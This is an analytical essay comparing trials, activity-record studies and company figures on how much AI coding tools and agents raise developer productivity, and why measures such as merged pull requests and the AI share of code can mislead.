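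The researcher calls the result a soft upper bound. The model's estimates were checked against only 34 human estimates. They were usually too high, though typically within a factor of two or three. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-ups at the end of the day, and all of their estimates were lower than the ones from the transcripts. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures on engineers' time, which also rely on language models as judges.

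The transcripts suggest that timing single tasks can understate the benefit for someone who supervises several agents at once, though the extra tasks may be less valuable. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The early-2025 trial assigned tasks one by one, and its developers mostly used tools that kept them busy.

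METR (2026) gives an example of this last problem in a note on how AI changes the tasks people choose. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for pull requests, the engineer can write four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

There are three reasonable answers to how much more productive the engineer is. The old mix of work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is

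$$\frac{\sqrt{4\times 8}}{\sqrt{4\times 4}}-1\approx 41\%$$

The estimates of the gain diverge quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent on the old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on the new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In the transcript study, one person checked eight pull requests for such work and judged that the staff member wouldn't otherwise have done 3.5 of them.

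This helps explain why estimates of AI's effect disagree so much even when nobody has made a mistake. Trials based on the work people did before AI tend to give low estimates, while studies of the work they now do with AI give high ones. Estimates also depend on whether researchers ask about speed or value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, and the median respondent put the change in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is this large, and an obvious one is the gap between how fast people feel they work and their measured speed.

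The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), returns to random assignment but gives every participant AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

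Because everyone has a capable assistant and the same job, participants have little reason to refuse to take part or to withhold their best tasks. But the experiment can't estimate the speed-up over working by hand. It is also a pilot on a single task whose result a computer can time, the kind of work that suits agents best. And when progress on a task flattens out, a slightly better result can look like a large speed-up. If the Opus 4.6 group gained almost nothing in its last three hours, the Fable 5 group would need only a small advantage to reach the same level much sooner.

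| Trial | What chance decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Who had autocomplete | 55.8% less time on one small program |
| Cui and colleagues | Who had autocomplete | 26% more completed tasks |
| METR, early 2025 | Which tasks allowed AI | 19% more time (from 2% to 39% more) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Which tasks allowed AI | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
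| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Which tasks allowed AI | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
| METR, November 2026 | Which AI model people used | Same result in about 45% less working time |

No trial covered here compares late-2026 agents with work by hand. METR's method for making this comparison stopped working just as agents were becoming reliable, by Willison's dating. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as improving rapidly, so a slowdown with early-2025 models is poor evidence that current models slow developers down.

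METR has also tried to measure acceleration across a whole company without a trial. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, but that share is a judgement because there was no control group.

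### Two-hour tasks and whole systems

In its first trial, METR asked developers for tasks that would take at most two hours and told them to break up anything longer. The average was about two hours. This let METR collect 246 results from 16 people, but it also meant that the developers had decided how the work fitted into the project before timing began. Choosing a system's structure and dividing a vague request into tasks of that size are a large part of what proponents of the strong version of the missing-software argument doubt AI can do.

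Savings on small tasks also don't make large systems cheap. A program that needs 3,000 two-hour tasks takes 6,000 hours, or about three person-years. An 18 percent saving on every task would still leave 4,920 hours, so someone who couldn't afford the program before still couldn't. Trials like METR's could therefore show steady gains for years while the number of large systems hardly changed, and that wouldn't mean AI can't code.

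The agents that ported Bun made the project feasible in a different way, by doing most of the work while one engineer watched. The port would have taken about three person-years by hand, so nobody would have entered it in a trial that might randomly forbid AI, and a trial of two-hour tasks would have excluded it anyway. A 19 percent slowdown on small fixes in familiar code was therefore no guide to whether agents could rewrite half a million lines a year later. Likewise, a trial in which developers made such fixes twice as fast with AI wouldn't show that agents can design a system.

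Researchers could in principle run a trial on whole systems by writing a description of a program, randomly assigning teams to build it with agents or by hand, and comparing the results after a year of use. If the program took three person-years to build by hand and each method had ten teams, the teams working by hand would need 30 person-years before any upkeep. Comparing two generations of agents on the same description, as METR's November pilot did for one script, would take far less human work. It could show whether newer agents need less human time to finish a large system, or get further with the same amount.

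## What activity records from developers and companies show

Developers in METR's study avoided working without AI, but studies of activity records don't require anyone to stop using it. However, people choose when to use the tools, so the results depend heavily on which comparison the researchers make.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents that run in a terminal, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* covers tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. The engineers already had Copilot in their editors, with autocomplete, chat and an agent mode, so the study measures only what the terminal agents added.

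The researchers first estimated how many pull requests engineers who started using an agent in the first week would have merged without it. They randomly sorted engineers who never used either tool into ten groups, used 461 days of history to learn how the adopters' output moved with that of the groups, and projected this relationship forward. The adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than this forecast, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, they found a change of about −1 percent, close to the zero expected if the method works.

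The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, but the intervals overlap too much to show a decline. The forecast could be wrong if early adopters were about to start busy projects, or if people who hadn't tried an agent by the end of April were moving into work with less coding.

The second method avoids this problem by comparing each engineer with himself or herself. Roughly,

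$$\log E[M_{iw}]=\alpha_i+\tau_w+\beta_d$$

Here $M_{iw}$ is the number of merged pull requests by engineer $i$ in week $w$, and $d$ is the number of days the engineer used an agent that week, with $\beta_0=0$. The term $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between engineers, such as skill, and $\tau_w$ removes anything that affects the whole company in one week, such as a public holiday. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more.

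These figures probably partly reflect how busy each week was. Five days of use require at least five days of work, while a week without use may include leave or a lot of meetings. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), an earlier study of Copilot's editor tools, dealt with this better by adjusting for the hours each engineer spent in coding programs and web browsers. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and found that they completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. Measuring use in days instead of interactions with the tool raised the figure to 54 percent, perhaps because days of use partly measure attendance.

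Heilman and colleagues also looked for other signs of a busy or unusual week. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel and similar programs predicted almost no change in pull requests, and an engineer's use of Copilot for coding predicted only 1 to 2 percent more pull requests from teammates. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' work in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so they weren't writing more by reviewing less. None of these checks can rule out that engineers use Copilot most in weeks when the work suits it.

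In the 2026 study, weeks with any use of Copilot CLI had 25 percent more merged pull requests, while weeks with any use of Claude Code had 11 percent more. The underlying model probably doesn't explain the difference, since Copilot can run Anthropic's models too. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

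### The company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

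The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output changed little when the order went out. Each developer's output rose when they began using AI and rose further as they used it more.

To separate AI's effect from everything else that happened at the company, the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month. Their main model is roughly

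$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta_1A_{it}+\beta\log(1+C_{i,t-1})$$

where $y_{it}$ is developer $i$'s pull requests in month $t$, $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI that month, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$ remove lasting differences between developers and changes that affected everyone in the same month.

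The estimate of $\beta_1$ is 0.11, which means adoption raised output by about 12 percent ($e^{0.11} \approx 1.12$). At the amount of use the researchers observed in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which makes output 1.46 times its old level. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines goes with only about 1.7 percent more pull requests. This is an association, because developers who ship more also accumulate more lines.

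Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent. Neither gain is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The 1.46 figure also leaves out any benefit that reached all developers at once, such as better models or automated reviewers. They therefore put AI's effect on the company somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

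Tool spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to roughly $19. This is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, so the cost of AI doesn't cancel the gain.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests.

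The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because people reverse a faulty change only after noticing the fault, and they were reading less of the code.

### Whole open-source projects

Studies of open-source projects give a less favorable picture, at least when they include a comparison group. Without one, the results can be misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that ten projects went from 270 commits in total to 1,841 after adopting an agent called OpenHands. The paper presents this 6.8-fold increase only as a description, because some of the projects had barely started when they adopted the agent and would have gained commits anyway.

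*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The comparison group was 1,380 projects without such a file, matched on the previous six months of activity, among other things.

In the first month after adoption, commits rose by 55 percent and the projects added three to five times as many lines of code. The rise in commits fell to 14.5 percent in the second month, and there was no significant gain after that. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and both increases lasted.

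Much of the rise in complexity came from projects getting bigger. The measure adds up how hard the code is to follow across a whole project, so more code usually means a higher total. After adjusting for size and other trends, He and colleagues found that Cursor increased complexity by 9 percent, which is a better estimate of how much more convoluted the code itself became.

Complexity doesn't seem to be the main reason the speed gain disappeared. The researchers estimate that it would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity to cancel Cursor's boost. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when someone was still editing the project's Cursor settings, which supports this explanation. However, people may also be more likely to keep editing those settings in busy projects.

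Agarwal and colleagues applied the same method to autonomous agents, which on average sped up only the projects without earlier AI editors. These projects added at least 49 percent more lines in each of the six months after adoption. In projects where developers already used AI editors, commits rose by 16 to 28 percent at first but were down about 35 percent by month six. Complexity in these projects had begun to rise two months before their first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of that increase.

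*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable result, using developers' saved conversations with AI tools from open-source projects. In 608 projects whose first saved conversation came after the project went public, average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 afterward. Among 114 larger and more mature projects, activity rose briefly and then declined significantly.

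The study by Fang and colleagues has no comparison group, and many open-source projects slow down after an active start whether or not their developers use AI. The developers may also have used AI earlier without saving the conversations. The study gives good reason to doubt that adopting AI lastingly increases a typical project's commits, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

### Why people, projects and companies give different results

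A project's output includes the work of all its contributors, whether or not they use AI. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors. If one of three equally active contributors adopts Cursor and produces 50 percent more, the project's output rises by only about 17 percent.

Output counts for a single project can also miss gains that go elsewhere, since a developer who finishes a feature in half the time may spend the rest of the evening on a different project. Counting each person's work across all projects would capture those gains, and the adopters whom Demirer and colleagues studied worked on more repositories. Volunteers can also drop a project or a tool whenever they like, while paid engineers have to keep working on the company's product.

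Company totals have the opposite problem, because they include the effects of everything that changed at the same time, not just individual developers' use of AI. In the company that ordered a doubling, the total rose 109 percent, while the comparison between colleagues attributed about 46 percent to each developer's own adoption and use.

| Unit | Study | Compared with | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
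| Person | Heilman and colleagues, 16,223 engineers | Same engineer's weeks without Copilot | 40.5% more pull requests in heaviest weeks |
| Person | *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, first-week adopters | Forecast from engineers who used neither tool | 24% more merged pull requests |
| Person | *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 564 developers with enough data | Colleagues in the same month | 12% on adoption, 46% at April 2026 use |
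| Company | Same study | Early 2025 | 109% more pull requests per active developer |
| Project | He and colleagues, 806 projects | 1,380 similar projects | 55% more commits in month one, no lasting gain |
| Project | Agarwal and colleagues, 518 projects | Similar projects | 36% more commits if agents came first, 3% if editors did |
| Project | Fang and colleagues, 608 projects | Same projects earlier | No sustained rise in commits |

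The unit of measurement can't explain all the disagreement, because the tools also differ. Most of the Cursor projects adopted it before agents were reliable, by Willison's dating, while Microsoft's engineers were using the agents of 2026. The Microsoft researchers cite both the unit of measurement and the tools to explain why their gain lasted and the Cursor gain didn't. A study that followed the same people across all their projects over the same months could separate the two effects.

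### What a merged pull request measures

Most of the company studies count merged pull requests, which vary in how much work they represent. If the number of pull requests rises by 46 percent and their average value falls by about 32 percent, their total value stays about the same.

The average could fall if developers split their work into smaller pull requests, but neither company study found signs of this. At the company with the target, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. At Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues found that pull requests touching seven or more files increased the most, by 70 percent in the heaviest weeks. Pull requests stayed about the same size in two open-source projects for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. In vLLM, the median number of added lines was 18 in the earliest period and 19 in the latest, while merged pull requests rose 21-fold, according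 to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Many new contributors account for some of that growth, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect.

When agents write the code, though, line counts are a weak test of whether developers are splitting changes into more pull requests. If an agent writes twice as many lines as a person would and the developer splits the change in two, each pull request is as long as the person's would have been. The number of files per pull request is harder to inflate this way, and it didn't fall in vLLM or at the company with the target.

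A merge also doesn't always mean that someone other than the author approved the code. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 public pull requests by Claude Code users. In 95 percent of merges, the person who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90 percent of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. When authors merge their own code without outside approval, the merge shows that they were satisfied with it.

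Hua tested whether better models lead to more merged work by studying an interruption in access to Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, and it was restored on 1 July. Hua compared 297 people who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from about −5 to +10 percent.

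The merge rate had little room to rise, because developers were already merging about 95 percent of their pull requests. The weekly count of merged pull requests has no such limit, but comparing the week before an upgrade with the week after may not give people enough time to start giving the new model harder work. Hua thinks developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the number of merged pull requests can stay level while AI ability improves a lot, so it is a poor way to track that ability. Over a longer period, Demirer and colleagues did see commits rise after a better model came out.

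A public target also gives people a reason to increase the number itself. The researchers at the company with the target checked for this. If developers had been padding their counts, output should have jumped for everyone soon after the order, and it didn't. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

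These checks make it unlikely that the doubling was mostly padding, but they don't measure the value of the extra work. The bug fixes are hard to interpret because a fix can either improve the product by removing an old fault or only restore it by removing one that an agent recently introduced. The researchers had no records of the faults, so they couldn't tell which kind of fix had increased, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

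### Old and large codebases

AI's gains on old code matter a lot for the strong version of the missing-software argument, because a large system is old code for most of its life. The company that ordered a doubling had a core program dating from 2012 and many newer services. After developers adopted AI, their pull requests rose by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones. The 12 percent rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was.

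These two figures come from a simpler model that doesn't adjust for each calendar month, so both probably include some growth that had other causes. The gap between them is more reliable than either number, and it means that adoption raised output about 28 percent more in newer code than in older code. The average gain in this model was 42 percent, so the older repositories' 12 percent is not comparable with the 12 percent gain on adoption.

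Agents may struggle with old code because much of the knowledge about how it works is unwritten, which METR's first trial gave as one reason for the slowdown it found in mature projects. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of age. Developers may also have spent the time they saved on new services, where there was more to build. In that case, output in the old code would hardly rise even if AI made every change to it much faster. Recording the hours spent on each repository would help settle this.

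Microsoft's engineers work on many different products and still merged 24 percent more, which suggests that useful gains aren't confined to small new projects, though the study doesn't separate old code from new. Among open-source projects, Fang and colleagues found that AI accounted for a larger share of commits in smaller codebases with fewer contributors. After they adjusted for size and other characteristics, a project's age made no clear difference, so size may matter more than age.

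Bun's port relied on excellent tests, which old company systems may lack. Researchers have rarely studied agents working on such systems. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost none of the studies it reviews cover existing company systems under regulatory constraints.

Systems that agents build will become old code too, possibly sooner than people expect. An agent can write as much code in two weeks as a team once wrote in years, and there may never have been anyone who understood all of it. If its complexity also grows faster than its size, as it did in the Cursor projects, later changes could become slow even for the agents that wrote it. None of these studies follows AI-written systems for long enough to find out. The company's repositories created since 2022 could provide a test. Its developers gained 44 percent there, compared with 12 percent in old code. If the 44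 percent gain shrinks toward 12 percent as the repositories age, even while agents improve, it would suggest that agents are still much better at starting large systems than at maintaining them.

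## What the share of code written by AI measures

Few companies publish activity records, but many announce the share of their new code that AI wrote. The announced shares have risen from about a quarter to over 90 percent in two years.

### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what app they were making, choose its overall design, fit new code to old and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make people more productive while they still had those tasks to do, but that it would eventually do those tasks too.

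The six months ended in September 2025. That month Amodei put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it applied to many teams, not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this. It draws on conversations with Anthropic employees and estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged, and 90 percent on only a minority of teams.

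Anthropic later published more careful figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent in May. Its stock-market prospectus puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90 percent in September, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If the two figures count the same thing, Anthropic probably reached 90 percent eight to twelve months later than forecast. The Redwood post's guess of nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast was about right or slightly early.

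Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. A high share is easier to reach at Anthropic, which makes the tool and whose staff have reasons to use it as much as possible, including to learn what it can do. OpenAI is in a similar position. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave a share close to Anthropic's 80 percent in April 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but he counted code that the company's models "co-authored" as well as code they wrote alone.

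Google, a much larger company with a lot of old code, has published a longer series of figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the share was around 30 percent in 2025 and reached 50 percent by that autumn. In April 2026 it reached 75 percent, with engineers reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Amodei's forecast had therefore not come true at Google a year after he made it.

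### How one week's work can give 20 or 90 percent

Suppose the team behind the note-taking app merges 1,000 lines in a week. An agent wrote 800 of them, people typed 100, and a tool without AI generated the other 100, which list the exact versions of the libraries the app uses. The agent also wrote 1,000 lines of scripts that the team ran once and threw away. The agent's 800 merged lines went in as one pull request, and the other 200 went in as four small ones.

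The team can accurately report four different figures for the AI share. The share is 80 percent of merged lines, but it rises to 89 percent if the team ignores the automatic list, and to 90 percent if it counts the list and the discarded scripts. The AI share of pull requests is only 20 percent.

Anthropic's numbers differed for much the same reasons. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code, when the measured share of merged lines was over 80 percent. The company considers the lower figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and because ordinary tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines.

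An editor with autocomplete can measure the share differently, by counting characters:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accepted characters}}{\text{accepted characters}+\text{typed characters}}$$

Suppose a developer accepts 300 suggested characters, deletes 200 of them and types 200 new ones. The formula gives 60 percent, although AI wrote only a third of the remaining code. Searls suspected that this happens often. The formula gives too low a figure if the developer pastes a function from a chatbot and the editor counts it as typed or doesn't count it at all.

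Counting merged lines avoids the problem of deleted suggestions, but companies still have to work out whether a person or an AI wrote each line. Before February 2025, Anthropic's measured share was in the low single digits, while Google was reporting over a quarter. The gap probably came from how the companies measured, since the makers of Claude are unlikely to have used AI only a tenth as much as Google's engineers did. Anthropic's method probably missed code that its staff copied from a chat window, while Google counted autocomplete. If so, part of Anthropic's rise from a few percent to over 80 percent came from staff switching to a tool whose work the company could trace.

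Researchers without access to a company's records can look for commits that credit an AI tool. Claude Code, for example, can add a line naming Claude as co-author to the commit message. The line appears whether Claude wrote the whole commit or corrected one word, and the developer can remove it. Many other tools don't add such a line.

### Detecting AI code from its style

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) uses a trained classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to estimate how much open-source Python code AI had written. This method doesn't require the code to include a line crediting the AI.

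The researchers trained the classifier to tell human-written functions from AI-written ones. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. The human examples were mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To make the AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description, so the two versions did roughly the same thing. Given a random AI function and a random human one, the classifier ranks the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time.

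The researchers applied it to 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by about 160,000 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the US, 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, 20 percent in India, and smaller shares in Russia and China.

Even a good classifier can distort a share, because it makes mistakes in both directions. If it catches a fraction $d$ of AI functions and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human ones, and the true share is $p$, the raw share is

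$$m=p\,d+(1-p)\,f$$

With $d=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a true share of 20 percent would look like 26 percent, because there are four times as many human functions as AI functions, and some of them are flagged by mistake. A true share of 80 percent would look like 74 percent. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, but the rates change as models and programming styles do. Daniotti and colleagues found that their classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and on code from real conversations with AI, and that retraining it helped.

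They compared each developer's output between quarters, much as the Microsoft researchers did between weeks. Their main result is that going from no AI use to a 29 percent share was associated with 3.6 percent more commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain, with an estimated 6.2 percent more commits, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain.

The newest GitHub users relied on AI the most, for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. But the newest users gained the least from it. The researchers suggest that experienced developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI code.

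The 3.6 percent estimate is probably too low. Errors in measuring each developer's AI use tend to shrink the effect, and the estimates rose substantially when the researchers corrected for this. They calculate that the gains found in experiments would imply 6.0 to 15.7 percent at the same level of use. The data also end in 2024, before supervised agents appeared.

### From a share to an amount of code

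If people still wrote as much code as before, a 29 percent AI share would mean 41 percent more code in total, since $1/(1-0.29)\approx1.41$. A 90 percent share would also mean ten times as much code under that assumption. If AI only wrote code that people would otherwise have typed, the total would not change at either share.

Most cases should fall in between. Let $s$ be the AI share, and let $r$ be the fraction of AI code that replaces code people would otherwise have written. The rest of the AI code is additional. If $T_0$ is the old total and $T$ the new one, then $T=T_0+(1-r)\,s\,T$, so

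$$\frac{T}{T_0}=\frac{1}{1-(1-r)\,s}$$

If half of the AI code replaces human code, a 90 percent share means only 82 percent more code, not ten times as much.

| | AI share | Total if people wrote as much as before | Measured change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US open-source Python, end of 2024 | 29% of functions | 1.41 times | 1.036 times as many commits |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Over 80% of merged lines | Over 5 times | 8 times as much code per engineer per day |
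| Anthropic, late summer 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions | Over 10 times | Over 45 times as much code per engineer per day |

Taken at face value, the Python figures imply that about 88 percent of the AI functions replaced functions that people would have written anyway. But the AI share is measured in functions, while output is measured in commits. If developers with AI also put 10 percent more functions into each commit, the number of functions rose by 14 percent rather than 3.6 percent, and the replaced fraction falls to about 58 percent. Because the estimate is so sensitive to commit size, it shows only that a good deal of the AI code probably replaced code that people would have typed themselves.

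Anthropic's figures have the opposite problem, because its output grew by more than the AI share can explain. If the average engineer produces 45 times as much code as in 2024 and AI wrote 90 percent of it, the other 10 percent is 4.5 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers who mostly direct and review agents are not typing 4.5 times as much as they used to. Either the true share is close to 98 percent, which would leave the amount of human-written code unchanged, or a lot of the code not attributed to AI came from Claude or ordinary tools.

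The rise from 8 to 45 times within a quarter is also suspiciously steep. The earlier figure describes what Anthropic calls the typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents can raise a lot. The agents that ported Bun, for instance, produced a million-line change under one engineer. Better models may account for much of the rise, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

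Anthropic warns that even the factor of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce around four times as much, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimated in an October 2026 assessment that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, so a company can evidently write dozens of times as much code without speeding up its progress by nearly as much.

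One reason, according to the Redwood post, is that AI makes it easy to write code of very little value, which raises the AI share while adding little to useful output. The post's guess is that a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Suppose a team keeps writing its usual 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. The AI share is then 90 percent, and the team's output is worth 1.9 times as much as before.

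One commenter on the post disagreed, expecting at least a fourfold gain because good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they commit. In the same example, a fourfold gain requires each AI line to be worth a third as much as a human one. The disagreement is about the value of the additional code, which line counts don't measure.

### AI's share of activity on GitHub

GitHub's figures cover far more developers than any company's. According to EconoTimes, agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September. An agent that starts a pull request has written the first draft, and a person may then rewrite, merge or close it.

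Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. They therefore started about 18 million of the some 108 million pull requests in March, leaving about 90 million without a known agent. The same calculation for September leaves around 150 million or more. Pull requests without a known agent thus grew by at least half while the agents' share more than doubled. Either agents' pull requests mostly added to what people were already doing, or many people were opening pull requests in their own names for code that an agent had written.

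*Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker from Amplifying, found signs of an agent in 32.5 percent of the public pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September. That is lower than GitHub's figure, as expected for a tracker without access to private repositories or GitHub's internal records.

Commit counts give a very different impression. Malo and colleagues searched public commits for AI credit lines and the names of AI accounts, and found 16.46 million in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. That is only about 0.2 percent of the 7.38 billion commits that GitHub's engineers counted that month, but the true share must be much higher, because the larger total includes private repositories and the search was incomplete.

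The growth rate is more useful than the level, but it also rises when people switch from an AI tool that doesn't sign its commits to one that does. Claude Code accounts for 87 percent of the credited commits, which may reflect how reliably it signs them as well as how many people use it.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, by Khosravani and Mockus, measured how much each detection method misses in a census of more than 180 million repositories. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the data up to October 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's account, as most adoption studies do, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. Searching commit messages as well found the rest.

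Other tools rarely appear in commits. By December 2024, GitHub Copilot had left a settings file in 92,276 projects but appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits, and Cursor had left files in 28,909 projects but no trace in commits. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but nearly absent from commits, and the reverse is true of Claude Code. Counting pull requests misses 79 percent of the Claude Code users found by counting commits.

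In public data, agents appear to mostly build new features when researchers count pull requests, but mostly do maintenance when they count commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people deploy each tool and how researchers detect it, rather than to the tools themselves.

### What a high share proves

If AI writes a high share of merged code, that is evidence of its ability, because merged code has passed some kind of check. At Google, engineers approve the AI's code, and tests usually run too. If AI writes three quarters of the code that goes into products that billions of people rely on, it can write most of the code that a professional team accepts, as long as people choose the tasks and check the results. That suggests AI code is useful for more than demonstrations.

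A merge is weaker evidence that the code is good when reviewers are rushed or are AI systems. Human review became less common at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and human review has become a bottleneck.

The same share can also reflect very different abilities. A developer using autocomplete might type the start of every line and accept the rest, which could give an AI share of 75 percent while the developer makes every decision about the program. Another developer might describe a feature in one sentence, have an agent write it and then rewrite a quarter of the code. The share is again 75 percent, but the agent has planned the work, found the right files and corrected its own errors. Google's rise from a quarter to three quarters spans the change from autocomplete to agents, so the AI's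 ability may have grown much more than the share did.

The share stops being informative near 100 percent. When it rises from 90 to 99 percent, AI goes from writing 9 lines for each human line to writing 99, though the share has risen by only nine points. A company at 99 percent could get much better AI models, and its share could rise by at most one more point.

The share also doesn't measure the work that Amodei said programmers would still have to do. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development. Claude wrote 90 percent of the code in the month the estimate appeared, so people can evidently still lead most of the work when AI writes nearly all the code.

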